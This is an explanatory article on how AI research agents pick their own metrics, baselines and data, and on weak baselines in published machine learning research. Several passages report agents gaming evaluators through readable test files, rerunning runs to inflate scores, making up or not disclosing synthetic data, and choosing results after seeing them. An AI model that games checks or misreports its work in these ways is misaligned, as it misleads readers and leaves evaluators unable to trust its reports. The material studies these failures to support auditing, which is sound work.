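# How AI research agents choose their own metrics, baselines and comparisons

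## What an agent decides when a research task has no fixed metric

An AI research agent is a language model connected to software, called a scaffold, that lets it read files, write and run code, and keep notes over hours or days. It can take a machine learning question, search the literature, invent a method, train models to test it and write up the results as a paper. Some questions come with a score that the agent has to raise. When there is no score, the agent also has to decide what would count as an answer by choosing what to measure, which existing method to compare against, what data to use and how much computing power to use. Those choices can make a useless method look good or a promising one look bad, even when every number in the paper is genuine.

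Human researchers have the same freedom and have often misused it, most visibly by comparing new methods with weak older ones. Agents run far more trials in a day than humans do. An evaluator can also reset an agent and run it again under changed conditions, which nobody can do with a human scientist.

### How a machine learning comparison works

Researchers split their data so they can estimate how a model will do on examples it has never seen. The model learns from the training data. The researcher uses the validation data to choose among settings, such as how large a correction the model makes after each mistake, and holds back the test data until the end. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), a study of two automated research systems, splits one of its datasets into 20,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test examples, and states the usual rule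 that researchers should use the test set only once. Anyone who scores twenty variants on the test set and keeps the best has picked partly by luck, which will not carry over to new data.

The metric is the number used to score a method, such as accuracy, the share of test examples the model gets right. A benchmark is a dataset with a scoring rule. The baseline is the existing or simple method that the new one has to beat.

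Chance also affects a model's score. Training starts from random values and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the random seed fixes both. The same training setup run with five seeds gives five slightly different scores, so careful researchers report the average and the spread. During a run the software also saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which a researcher can score separately because the last one is not always the best.

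The agent also decides the compute budget, usually counted in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour). Most methods improve with longer training and with tuning, which means trying several settings and keeping whichever does best on the validation data. A comparison at a matched budget gives the new method and the baseline the same training time, compute and tuning effort.

### Who makes the decisions

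In a fixed-metric task the evaluator sets nearly all of this. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, wrote eight such tasks to measure how well models design experiments. The model under test proposes experiments and a separate coding agent carries them out. The model sees validation scores while it works, but its result is a test score that it never sees. Every attempt gets at most 40 hours on one high-end processor, and each model makes six attempts per task. Two reference points come with each task: a deliberately weak "naive" submission, and the best attempt by human experts working under the same budget. Jaffe and Sherburn then rescale a test score *y* as

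(*y* − *y*naive) / (*y*expert − *y*naive),

so that 0 means no better than the naive submission and 1 means level with the expert. A model cannot raise this number by finding a weaker opponent. *ResearchGym* (2026) has a similar arrangement: each task inherits its metric from a published paper, and the task's own grader computes it.

An open-ended task sets a question but no metric, baseline or correct answer. To build some, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, took published machine learning papers, kept the research question and its context, and withheld the method and the conclusions. An agent that starts from such a question has to decide, in roughly this order:

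1. what claim to test, since "better" can mean more accurate, cheaper, or more reliable on unusual inputs;
2. which datasets to use, whether to use them whole or in part, and whether to generate artificial data;
3. which metric to compute;
4. which baseline to run, and how much effort to spend tuning it;
5. how large a model to train, and how long to train each side;
6. how many seeds to run (with too few, the experiment is underpowered, meaning too small to detect the effect it looks for);
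7. which checkpoint to score, and whether to run the whole thing again after a disappointing result;
8. which results to put in the paper, and how much to tell the reader about the others.

In practice, agents don't follow this order strictly, because they return to earlier decisions. An agent that changes its metric after a first round of experiments has already seen results, so it may be engaging in post-hoc selection, which means deciding which result, metric or dataset to report after seeing the outcomes.

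### One method, several verdicts

In this example with invented numbers, an agent has devised a new method for training a small language model on math word problems, and the baseline is the standard method. The agent tuned its own method with ten trial runs. Each run of the new method takes 8 GPU-hours, while a run of the standard method usually takes 4. Scores are percentages averaged over five seeds, and single runs have a standard deviation of one percentage point.

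| Test problems and metric | Treatment of the baseline | New method | Baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School problems, first answer correct | Untuned, 4 GPU-hours | 72 | 64 | New method wins by 8 |
| School problems, first answer correct | Ten tuning runs, 4 GPU-hours | 72 | 72 | Tie |
| School problems, first answer correct | Ten tuning runs, 8 GPU-hours (matched budget) | 72 | 75 | New method loses by 3 |
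| School problems, at least one of eight answers correct | Matched budget | 90 | 86 | New method wins by 4 |
| Competition problems, at least one of eight answers correct | Matched budget | 47 | 52 | New method loses by 5 |

The eight-point win disappears when the baseline gets its own tuning runs, so the win came from tuning. Also doubling the baseline's training time puts the baseline ahead.

The metric matters in this example because the new method makes the model's answers more varied. Its first answer is slightly worse, but a set of eight answers contains a correct one more often. That helps if a program can check the answers and discard the wrong ones, but not if a student reads only one answer. On competition problems, the variety no longer makes up for the worse individual answers, and the baseline again does better.

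An agent that ran only the untuned comparison would report an eight-point gain, and the figure would be accurate. An agent could also break the tie without changing the baseline, by running its own method ten times and reporting the best run, which would score about a point and a half above the average. An agent that began with the competition problems might make the opposite mistake and drop a method that is useful wherever answers are easy to check.

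### Defensible, favorable, undisclosed, fabricated

A choice is defensible if an informed researcher could justify it without knowing how the results came out. Counting eight answers, for example, is defensible where a checker exists. But usually several options are defensible, and an agent can still pick among them by result. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) made this an experimental condition, in which a prompt told agents to search among defensible analyses for the result closest to a hypothesis.

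When an agent chooses an analysis because its results look favorable, the analysis can show no sign of it. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the example of an agent that studies how a minimum wage affects employment and can look at either teenagers or adults. Suppose it estimates the effect for both groups and reports the one for teenagers because it is larger. The code is correct and the description accurate, but the reported p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect) would be valid only if the agent had chosen teenagers in advance. Revising an analysis after looking at the data is enough to cause this problem, even if the agent doesn't intend to favor a result.

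An agent may also fail to disclose its choices. Luo and colleagues found runs in which an agent system had tested its method on only part of the supplied data, or on artificial data it had made, and the finished paper did not say so. The reason recorded in one log was harmless, faster prototyping, but the omission still misled readers. A favorable choice does less damage when the paper describes it in full, because readers can discount it.

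Fabrication means reporting a number that no experiment produced, or presenting made-up data as real. It seems rarer than the word's popularity suggests. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) manually checked 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run, which they call misattribution. A reader who has only the paper could take misattribution for invention or cherry-picking, though it may be neither.

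When an agent uses synthetic data, fabrication is hard to separate from non-disclosure. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) found fabrication or misrepresentation in 34.2% of 231 runs on tasks designed to tempt agents into misconduct. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), reports that all seven models in that benchmark generated synthetic data when the necessary data were missing, and differed only in whether they told the reader. Removing the explicit pressure to finish the task sharply reduced the undisclosed cases, but the models still made up data.

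These choices differ from tampering with a scorer that somebody else has set. Siow and colleagues left held-out test files readable in the agents' workspace and told the agents not to develop their methods on them. In 48.3% of the fixed-metric runs, their detection system found an agent exploiting test cases or gaming the evaluator. This breaks a stated rule, and an auditor can often subtract its effect. A LessWrong post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, does this for an Anthropic model whose task was to shorten the training time of an image classifier. One legitimate technique cut the time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, and the post classed other apparent gains as gaming, some of it unknowing. The auditor could separate these gains because the target was fixed. When the agent has picked its own metric or baseline, there may be no broken rule and no official score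 to restore. The auditor has to argue that another comparison would have been fairer, and then usually has to run it.

### Four explanations for a bad choice

Suppose an agent reports only the eight-point win over the untuned baseline. It may have chosen that comparison because it made the result look good. It may also have copied what papers in the field do, used the default settings without considering them, or wrongly judged that tuning the baseline would make no difference. A single paper is consistent with all of these explanations, so evaluators have to vary the conditions of the task and see whether the agent's choice changes.

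If the agent is pursuing a good-looking result, its choice should follow the results. Gunsilius and colleagues test for this by replaying an agent on subsamples of its data, some of which happen to flatter the analysis it first chose. They then estimate a ratio:

λ = (how often the agent picks the analysis when it looks favorable) / (how often it picks the analysis overall).

A λ of 1 means that the results made no difference, and a λ of 2 means that the agent picks the analysis twice as often when it looks good. Luo and colleagues used a similar method. They swapped the test scores of five candidate experiments, left the training and validation scores alone, and checked whether the systems' preference followed the test scores. Either method can show that a choice depends on results, but not that the agent meant to mislead. To judge intent, evaluators read the trace log, the record of everything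 the agent did and wrote, though it does not always settle the question. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe agents that reran near-identical training runs although they acknowledged in their transcripts that this would inflate the scores. Owen and Bye call this likely gaming, but leave open how far it reflected intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence.

The case for learned habit rests on the text used to train language models. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that AI systems learn too little about trying to prove an idea wrong because the scientific literature rarely records failed experiments. An agent with that habit would leave the baseline untuned before it had seen any result, so replaying it on altered data would not change that choice, though moving it to another field might. The habit should weaken or take another form on an invented task with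 no published papers, or in a field with strict conventions about baselines. If it persists there, the test is inconclusive, because a habit can generalize.

Inattention is the easiest problem to catch, because shuffling the options reveals it. Luo and colleagues randomized the order of the benchmarks they offered, and one of the two systems they tested mostly picked the first four on the list, whatever they were. This kind of inattention should hurt the agent's own method about as often as it helps.

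Poor judgment should also produce errors in both directions, but those errors should persist after shuffling. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) saw agents discard their own most ambitious hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data, which is hard to reconcile with seeking flattering results. They found no significant gaming, but disagreed about whether to call the problem a lack of creativity, poor judgment or an early commitment that the agents could not abandon. Another check is to ask the same model to review the flawed comparison. If it spots the flaw at once, the error was not due to a lack of knowledge.

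Direct measurements of research judgment give mixed results. In TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn), the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the human experts' results with less than half their compute (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by agents with what human research communities went on to publish, and found that the agents fell well short of the humans. These results are compatible because TasteVal measured the choice of experiments once the score is given, and a model could be very good at that and still be bad at deciding what the score should be. So TasteVal is only weak evidence against poor judgment as an explanation for what agents do in open-ended tasks.

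The explanations can also combine. An agent might leave a baseline untuned through inattention and then keep it because the result looks good. Telling the two apart takes many replays, which are affordable when the agent is choosing from a list or analysing one dataset. But Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent six days and $3,000 of model usage for a single project. At that price, the evidence comes from a few runs and from people reading the logs.

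## Weak baselines in published machine learning papers and how they were exposed

Language models learn how to run comparisons partly from published papers, and many comparisons in those papers were unfair. In several fields, researchers have re-tested well-known results with a properly tuned simpler method and found that much of the reported progress disappeared. A 2009 analysis of text search, which predates the current wave of neural networks, concluded that years of published improvements had not accumulated. These cases show which choices caused the problem, but not how common it is across machine learning, because researchers tend to re-test fields they already suspect.

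### Simple methods left out or left untuned

A recommendation system predicts which films, articles or products a person will want. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 papers from four leading conferences that proposed neural networks for this task. They asked the original teams for missing code and data, but could reproduce the results of only seven papers. They then compared those seven methods with simple ones, such as suggesting items that similar users had liked, after tuning each simple method automatically for 35 rounds. Six of the seven neural methods often did worse than the simple ones. The exception, Mult-VAE, beat the simplest methods by 10 to 20%, but it was roughly level with a tuned linear model from 2011 on one of the metrics used in its own paper.

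Most of the original papers gave few details about how the researchers had tuned their baselines. One team had varied only one setting of its nearest-neighbor baseline. Another had omitted the crudest baseline, which recommends the most popular items to everyone. On one dataset, that baseline placed the right item in its top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural network.

The re-test was also uneven, because Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the simple methods afresh but mostly ran the neural ones with the settings in the original papers. That seems fair, since the original teams had chosen those settings for the same datasets, but it leaves open whether some of the neural methods would have won with more tuning. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), similarly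 found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

Weak baselines also spread from paper to paper. Later teams used one of the seven neural methods as a state-of-the-art comparison, although in the re-test it lost to simple methods on one of its two datasets and to a tuned linear model on the other. A new network could then look like an advance just by beating that method. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call this "phantom progress".

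In a perturbation experiment, biologists switch genes on or off in living cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Several groups have built foundation models (large networks trained on broad data, here from millions of cells) and used them to predict those changes without doing the experiment. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models. For experiments that changed two genes at once, the baseline added the effects of changing each gene alone. All seven deep models made substantially larger errors than this baseline, even though they had trained on 62 two-gene experiments and the baseline used none. No deep model consistently beat the average of the training experiments at predicting the effect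 of changing a gene that had not been changed in the training data.

The earlier papers had used baselines that were easy to beat. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced one of the seven models and, for single genes, compared it with a model that predicts no change at all, a model that passes effects along an inferred gene network, and an older neural network called CPA. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, CPA was never designed for unseen genes. They also suspect that the linear baseline in another team's paper predicted no change for any unseen gene.

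To avoid the opposite mistake, a comparison unfair to the deep models, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA perform worse, so the published comparison keeps the original version. Other groups have reported similar results. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods across ten datasets, and Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also beat the best deep models with a simple method. However, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the question still open and points to newer benchmarks with metrics on which the foundation models do better.

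### Comparisons under unequal conditions

In other fields, researchers chose a reasonable baseline but ran it under worse conditions than the new method. The clearest case is metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together ("metric" here means a distance). The competing methods differ mainly in their loss function, the formula that measures the network's error during training. Researchers had reported gains of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006.

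Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, tested 13 loss functions, plus one of them combined with a method for selecting training examples. They used the same network and image preparation throughout, gave every loss 50 rounds of tuning on validation data, and averaged ten final runs. Accuracy was roughly flat from 2006 to 2019. On a standard set of bird photographs, the contrastive loss, from 2006, retrieved an image of the right species first 68.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for a 2019 loss. Some newer losses did better on photographs of cars, where the best reached 85.5% against the contrastive loss's 81.8%. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Variance & Greediness*, compared seven losses on five datasets and still found the triplet loss, also from 2006, among the strongest at telling similar categories apart.

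Much of the apparent progress came from the choice of network. One widely cited 2017 paper paired its new loss with a network called ResNet50, while the competing methods used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already scores 48.7% on the bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet. Many teams also copied the old methods' scores from earlier papers instead of running the methods themselves. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of those scores to a 2016 implementation that used a tiny fraction of the available image pairs and set an important parameter to about ten times its best value. Most teams also used test accuracy to choose their best checkpoint. The choice of metric could also make a method look better than it was. On a dataset with about 20,000 categories, untrained networks scored around 80 out of 100 on one common metric.

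In time-series forecasting, the comparison was unequal because the methods produced their forecasts differently. Researchers had adapted Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict things like electricity use hundreds of steps ahead. These Transformers produced the whole forecast at once. The older methods predicted one step at a time, using each prediction as input for the next, so their errors accumulated.

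Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, suspected that this difference explained most of the gain. They built a baseline that also forecasts everything at once but has only one layer:

*X*future = *W* × *X*past,

where *X*past holds the last *L* observations, *X*future the next *T* values, and *W* is a table of *T* × *L* learned weights. Across nine datasets, this model and two slight variants of it beat five published Transformers, often with 20 to 50% less error. On exchange rates, even repeating the last observed value did better than every Transformer.

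Zeng and colleagues gave their linear models 336 past observations and the Transformers 96. They explain in an appendix that Transformers tend to get worse with longer inputs, so each side ran at its best length. That choice is defensible, but it affects the result. In another of the paper's tests, the plain linear model also gets 96 observations. It still wins easily on exchange rates (an error of 0.084 against 0.148 for the best Transformer at the shortest forecast length), but on hourly readings from power-grid equipment it loses slightly to the best Transformer at all four forecast lengths. The main conclusion survives, since a one-line formula should not come close to a large network, but the claim that linear models win in every case depends on the longer input.

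Research on fluid equations shows the same problem on a larger scale. Numerical methods for solving these equations can trade accuracy for speed, and machine learning is meant to solve them faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 76 articles claiming to beat a standard numerical method, and judged that 60 of them (79%) used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast, less accurate neural solver with a slow, precise numerical one, which would also have run much faster at the lower accuracy. Others used an inefficient numerical method as the baseline when far better ones existed.

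McGreivy and Hakim graded the articles themselves, which leaves room for disagreement, but they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. They re-ran ten of the results against stronger baselines, and the numerical method did better in seven. One solver went from 12 times faster than its baseline to at least 35 times slower. Another was still faster, but its reported thousandfold speedup fell to sevenfold. The articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains, so an unusually large gain is a reason to check the baseline.

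### Questionable practices and the incentives behind them

*Questionable practices in machine learning* (Leech et al., 2024) sorts such practices, which fall short of fraud, into contamination, cherry-picking and misreporting. Contamination means that information about the test data reaches the model or the people tuning it. This happened when the metric-learning teams chose checkpoints by test accuracy, and when two of the recommendation teams used test results to decide how long to train. Cherry-picking means choosing conditions that favor one's own method, including by weakening the baseline, for example by tuning it less. Misreporting occurs in the write-up. Musgrave and colleagues found that one 2019 paper did not mention that its code froze part of the network during training, a step worth two points of accuracy according to a note in the code.

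None of these requires an intent to deceive, and some of the problems the re-tests found don't fit the scheme well. For example, a team that copied a low score for the contrastive loss from an earlier paper had trusted a published number without degrading anything itself.

The strongest evidence that researchers choose what to report based on their results is McGreivy and Hakim's comparison of two groups of articles on fluid equations. All 76 articles in one group claimed that their method was faster than numerical methods or needed less computation, and 61 (80%) made that comparison in the abstract. The other group was a random sample of 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know to be slower than numerical methods at this task. Only five (8%) mentioned relative speed or computation in the abstract, and only seven mentioned it anywhere. The sample can't rule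 out other differences between the groups, but it looks very much like researchers chose their metric by its outcome.

McGreivy and Hakim attribute this to good intentions and bad incentives. Researchers want to find out where machine learning is useful and are less interested in reporting where it isn't. Reviewers reward new ideas and positive results, and careers in the field depend on the presumption that the methods work. Many researchers also lacked the specialist knowledge to choose a good numerical method. In recommendation research, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues note that beating some existing algorithms on one or two public datasets is often enough for a paper.

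An AI agent has no career to protect, but it can still reproduce the effects of researchers' career incentives if it imitates published papers or takes its baseline scores from them.

### Building the missing baseline automatically

These re-tests took specialists a lot of work and usually came years after the original papers. In October 2026, Ellington, Wang and colleagues tested whether a language model could do this work instead (*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*). They took 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that each proposed a deep learning method. The tasks include predicting how well a drug binds to a protein and how strong a composite material is. For each task, Claude Opus 5 made five independent attempts at a baseline. In each attempt, it wrote one script and ran it once, for at most 30 minutes on four processor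 cores, with no graphics processor and no pretrained models.

Ellington and colleagues score the result as

simple baseline strength = (*M*baseline − *M*trivial) / (*M*published − *M*trivial),

where each *M* is a score on the task's own metric. The trivial predictor does something like guessing the average every time. The scale works like the one in TasteVal, with the trivial predictor at 0 and the published deep learning method, in place of the human expert, at 1.

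One of the tasks is to predict finger forces from nerve and muscle recordings. The trivial predictor's error is 5.59 and the published method's is 1.95. The typical automatic baseline had a strength of 1.01, which corresponds to an error of about 1.91:

(1.91 − 5.59) / (1.95 − 5.59) = 3.68 / 3.64 ≈ 1.01.

The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the typical attempt matched or beat the published method.

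A baseline with a strength of 95% can still have a much larger error than the published method. In a task on the energies of layered materials, the trivial predictor has an error of 211.6 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, and the published method has an error of 9.6. A baseline with a strength of 95% would have an error of 19.7, about twice the published method's. Strength also depends on the choice of trivial predictor. In a task on how chemicals change gene activity, the trivial predictor reaches a correlation of 0.86 with the true values, and the published method reaches 0.97. A baseline with a correlation of 0.95 would have a strength of about 80%, but 98% if strength were measured from a correlation of zero.

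"Simple" is also a loose description of these baselines. The prompt asked for a reasonable baseline, not a simple one, and 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used a neural-network library. The hardware, the time limit and the ban on pretrained models kept the baselines modest. So a strength near 1 shows that a modest effort can match the published accuracy, but the method used may not be conceptually simple.

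### How the test answers stayed hidden

A baseline built by an AI agent proves little if the agent could see the test answers. Ellington and colleagues ran each attempt inside a sealed software environment containing the training data, the test inputs and an example of the required output format. They kept the test labels and grading data outside it and blocked all internet access except to the service running the language model. The agent estimated its accuracy on part of the training data, then submitted its predictions for grading outside the environment.

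Afterwards, the researchers audited the logs and found eight attempts that included a request for a file they had withheld (the trivial predictor or the published results). The file was absent each time. Separating the labels was not enough by itself to hide them, and the researchers had to drop one task from a side experiment because the number of times each row appeared in the test file revealed its label.

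The documentation was a weaker point because it stated the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks, and the agent read it in every attempt. A blind check would withhold that score. However, knowing the score doesn't reveal any test answers, and an agent that runs its script only once can't keep revising until it passes the target. The model may also have seen some of the papers or datasets during training, and a sealed environment can't undo that.

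### Failed attempts and extra compute

Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions, nearly all because of ordinary programming errors. The headline figures leave these out. Counting them as zero lowers the mean strength from 85.7% to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

Six tasks had a median strength below 0.5. In each, the agent had to work from raw data such as genetic sequences or atomic coordinates instead of a prepared table, and at least one attempt failed. Deep learning may have a real advantage on these tasks, since neural networks are good at extracting features from raw data. But the baselines did well on several other tasks with the same kinds of input, so the low scores could equally be due to poor attempts.

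Ellington and colleagues also tried larger budgets on a separate set of nine tasks:

| Budget for each attempt | Mean strength |
|---|---|
| One script, 30 minutes | 0.88 |
| One script, 150 minutes | 0.88 |
| Best of five 30-minute scripts, chosen by validation score | 0.90 |
| Ten rounds of revision | 0.92 |
| Five hours of revision, up to 50 rounds | 0.96 |

More running time alone made no difference, but chances to revise seemed to help. With only nine tasks, none of the gains is statistically significant. The comparison is also uneven. Agents in the 150-minute runs and both revision conditions could read documentation that usually stated the published score, while the others saw a redacted version. In two of the five-hour runs, the agent used published scores to estimate how its submission would do on the test.

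### Checking an agent's choice of baseline

An evaluator could use the same procedure to check an AI agent's research. The evaluator would take the dataset and metric from the agent's paper, give the training data to a separate model, and see whether a simple baseline matches the claimed result. This should work well for detecting the faults in the recommendation and gene studies, which left out a simple method or barely tuned it. It would take much less effort than a human re-test, and the evaluator could run it before anyone relied on the paper.

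The model building the baseline may not need to read the paper. Ellington and colleagues removed information step by step on nine tasks. Median baseline strength was 0.88 with the full text and 0.82 with no text, a difference that chance could easily explain. It fell to 0.17 when they took away the training data. An evaluator could therefore hide the agent's arguments and claimed score, which would make the check more independent.

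Hiding too much, though, can make the rebuilt baseline misleadingly weak. On the finger-force task, the documentation says to fit a separate model for each person and direction of movement. When the experiment left out that instruction, strength dropped from 1.01 to 0.15, even with the full paper available. An evaluator who saw only the 0.15 might conclude that the published method was far better than any simple method. A strong rebuilt baseline is good evidence against a claimed gain, but a weak one is less informative because the second model may just have misunderstood the task or written a poor script.

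The rebuilt baseline uses the paper's dataset and metric, so it can't show that either was a bad choice. SpectralCF, one of the recommendation methods, found 50% more of the relevant items than the best tuned baseline on the training and test split its developers had published. An automatic check on that split might well have confirmed the win. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noticed that the published test data was much more skewed toward popular items than a random split would be. When they made their own random splits, SpectralCF did no better than recommending the most popular items to everyone.

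The method also doesn't re-run the result it is checking. Ellington and colleagues took the published scores as given, so a score inflated by a lucky run or by peeking at the test set would make the rebuilt baseline look weaker than it is. A new method that beats a simple baseline may still fail to beat the best existing method. Stronger baselines make claims harder to sustain, but they don't help recover a promising idea that an agent dropped after an unfair test.

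It is less clear how far the approach extends beyond prediction tasks of this size. Many agents work on training language models, where one fair baseline run can take hours on a graphics processor and tuning takes many runs. The fluid-equation studies needed a fast numerical solver as a baseline, and even experienced specialists find it hard to choose one. Ellington and colleagues tested neither case. They used a single model on studies published in scientific journals. If the same model wrote both the agent's paper and the check on it, it might overlook the same strong baseline twice.

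In the 36 journal tasks, the evaluators controlled the data and could keep the test labels from the model. But an agent with an open-ended task often downloads or generates its own data, so it may have seen every label before anyone checks its work. The evaluator would then need fresh test data, or would have to compare a baseline built without the test labels with a score that the agent could have tuned to them.

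## A controlled test of which benchmarks, metrics and results agents pick

Rebuilding a baseline can show that a comparison was unfair, but it reveals little about why an agent chose that comparison. To study the choice directly, Luo and colleagues gave two AI research systems the same task many times, changed one feature of the options between runs, and recorded whether the systems' choices changed.

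One system was Agent Laboratory, from the chip company AMD and Johns Hopkins University (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, *Agent Laboratory*, 2025). Language models playing a PhD student and a postdoc agree on a plan, including which datasets to use and which models to train. Other agents then prepare the data and write the code. The other system was The AI Scientist v2, from the Japanese company Sakana AI. It writes up a research idea, tries many versions of the experiment and keeps building on whichever version looks best. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of three papers the system wrote scored above the average acceptance threshold at a conference workshop.

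### An invented task

Luo and colleagues invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each example is a row of colored shapes, such as a red triangle followed by a blue square, and a hidden rule determines whether its label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. The agent has to design a method that learns the rule from labeled rows and classifies new ones.

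The researchers invented a task because language models train on much of the internet and might already know the answers to a public dataset. Agents might also choose a public dataset because it is popular, and popular datasets are often easy, so the researchers could not have distinguished a preference for popularity from a preference for easy wins. Inventing the task also let the researchers set the difficulty of every dataset and add a known amount of error to the labels. However, the agents had no research conventions to follow, and they might choose differently among datasets they had read about.

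### Twenty datasets of hidden difficulty

For the benchmark experiment, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets, each slightly harder than the last because it had longer rows, more kinds of symbol or a more complicated rule. They sorted the datasets into five tiers of difficulty and gave them random five-letter names. The agents had to pick four datasets from a list that showed only each one's name and the best accuracy supposedly achieved on it so far, which was higher for the easier datasets. The order of the list changed at random from run to run.

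Agent Laboratory did this 1,000 times and picked from the list in 945 runs. In 779 of those (82.4%), it picked the first four datasets. A system picking four of the 20 at random would pick the first four about once in 4,845 runs. When the researchers removed the best scores from the instructions, Agent Laboratory still picked the first four in 738 of 927 runs (79.6%). The order was random, so the first four were as likely to be hard as easy, and the system showed no preference for either. This is the inattention described earlier as the easiest problem to catch.

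The AI Scientist v2 behaved differently. Luo and colleagues had it write 1,000 research ideas with the best scores visible and 1,000 without them. Only 350 and 308 of these ideas named any datasets, although the instructions required it. The choices in those ideas fell across the tiers as follows:

| Tier | Best scores shown | Best scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
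| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

An even spread would put 20% in each tier. Chance could explain how far the choices with hidden scores differ from that, but not how far the choices with visible scores do. So the scores clearly changed what the system picked, but it's harder to say why. With the scores hidden, the system had only meaningless names to go on, so its choices would be spread evenly whatever it was trying to do.

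Choosing datasets with high best scores would help a system report high accuracy. But the instructions also called for improvements over those scores, and 95% is harder to beat than 70%, so a system would have a reason to choose hard datasets, where it would be easier to beat the baseline. Systems may also have treated a high score as a sign that a dataset was well established. For some ideas, they may have deliberately paired easy datasets with very hard ones, which would explain why the extreme tier was chosen more often than the two tiers below it.

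The instructions probably influenced which benchmarks the agents picked. They told the agents to justify their choice by how the benchmarks "align with your algorithm's strengths", which comes close to asking for favorable ones. They also called for a method that worked across different row lengths, vocabularies and rules, which is a reason to test on a wide range of benchmarks. Repeating the test without the phrase about strengths would show how much of the 47.1% came from that wording.

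Luo and colleagues also write that the systems avoided benchmarks on which their own methods did well. This experiment can't support that, because both systems chose their benchmarks before training anything. The researchers stopped Agent Laboratory after it prepared its data, and never ran The AI Scientist v2's ideas.

### Two metrics that disagree

To test whether agents report whichever metric flatters them, Luo and colleagues needed metrics that were equally reasonable but gave different scores. They invented two. Shape-weighted accuracy counts a row more heavily if it contains more kinds of shape:

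shape-weighted accuracy = (number of kinds of shape, summed over correctly classified rows) / (the same sum over all rows).

Color-weighted accuracy does the same with colors. Suppose there are only two rows. The method correctly classifies the first, which has four kinds of shape in one color, but misclassifies the second, which has one kind of shape in four colors. Ordinary accuracy is 50%, shape-weighted accuracy is 4/5, or 80%, and color-weighted accuracy is 1/5, or 20%.

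The researchers then made the metrics disagree by mislabeling some of the test data. In one version they flipped the labels on 30% of the rows with all four shapes, which lowers the shape metric more. In the other they flipped the labels on 30% of the rows with all four colors, which lowers the color metric more. As a check, they ran a simple method that scored about 95% on both metrics with clean labels. It scored 68.0% on the shape metric and 71.5% on the color metric in the first version, and 66.6% on shape and 61.6% on color in the second.

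They also varied which metric the instructions listed first and ran each system ten times under each of the four combinations. The table shows how many runs reported each metric. No run reported the color metric alone.

| System | Listed first | Favorable metric | Shape only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Shape | Color | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Shape | Shape | 10 | 0 | 0 |
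| Agent Laboratory | Color | Color | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Color | Shape | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Shape | Color | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Shape | Shape | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Color | Color | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Color | Shape | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Agent Laboratory's first two rows are identical, but they would differ if it had been choosing the favorable metric. With the shape metric listed first, it reported only that metric every time, even when the color metric would have looked better. Across both systems, the color metric was the favorable one in 40 runs. The systems never reported it alone in those runs, and in 12 of them they reported only the shape metric.

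With the color metric listed first, Agent Laboratory reported only the shape metric in three of the ten runs where the shape metric was favorable, and in none of the ten where the color metric was favorable. This might suggest a preference for favorable results, but chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

When the color metric was listed first, Agent Laboratory mostly reported both metrics, so the order effect isn't simply a matter of picking the first one listed. Luo and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the logs show that the system chose its metric while writing the plan, before it had any test scores that could have influenced the choice.

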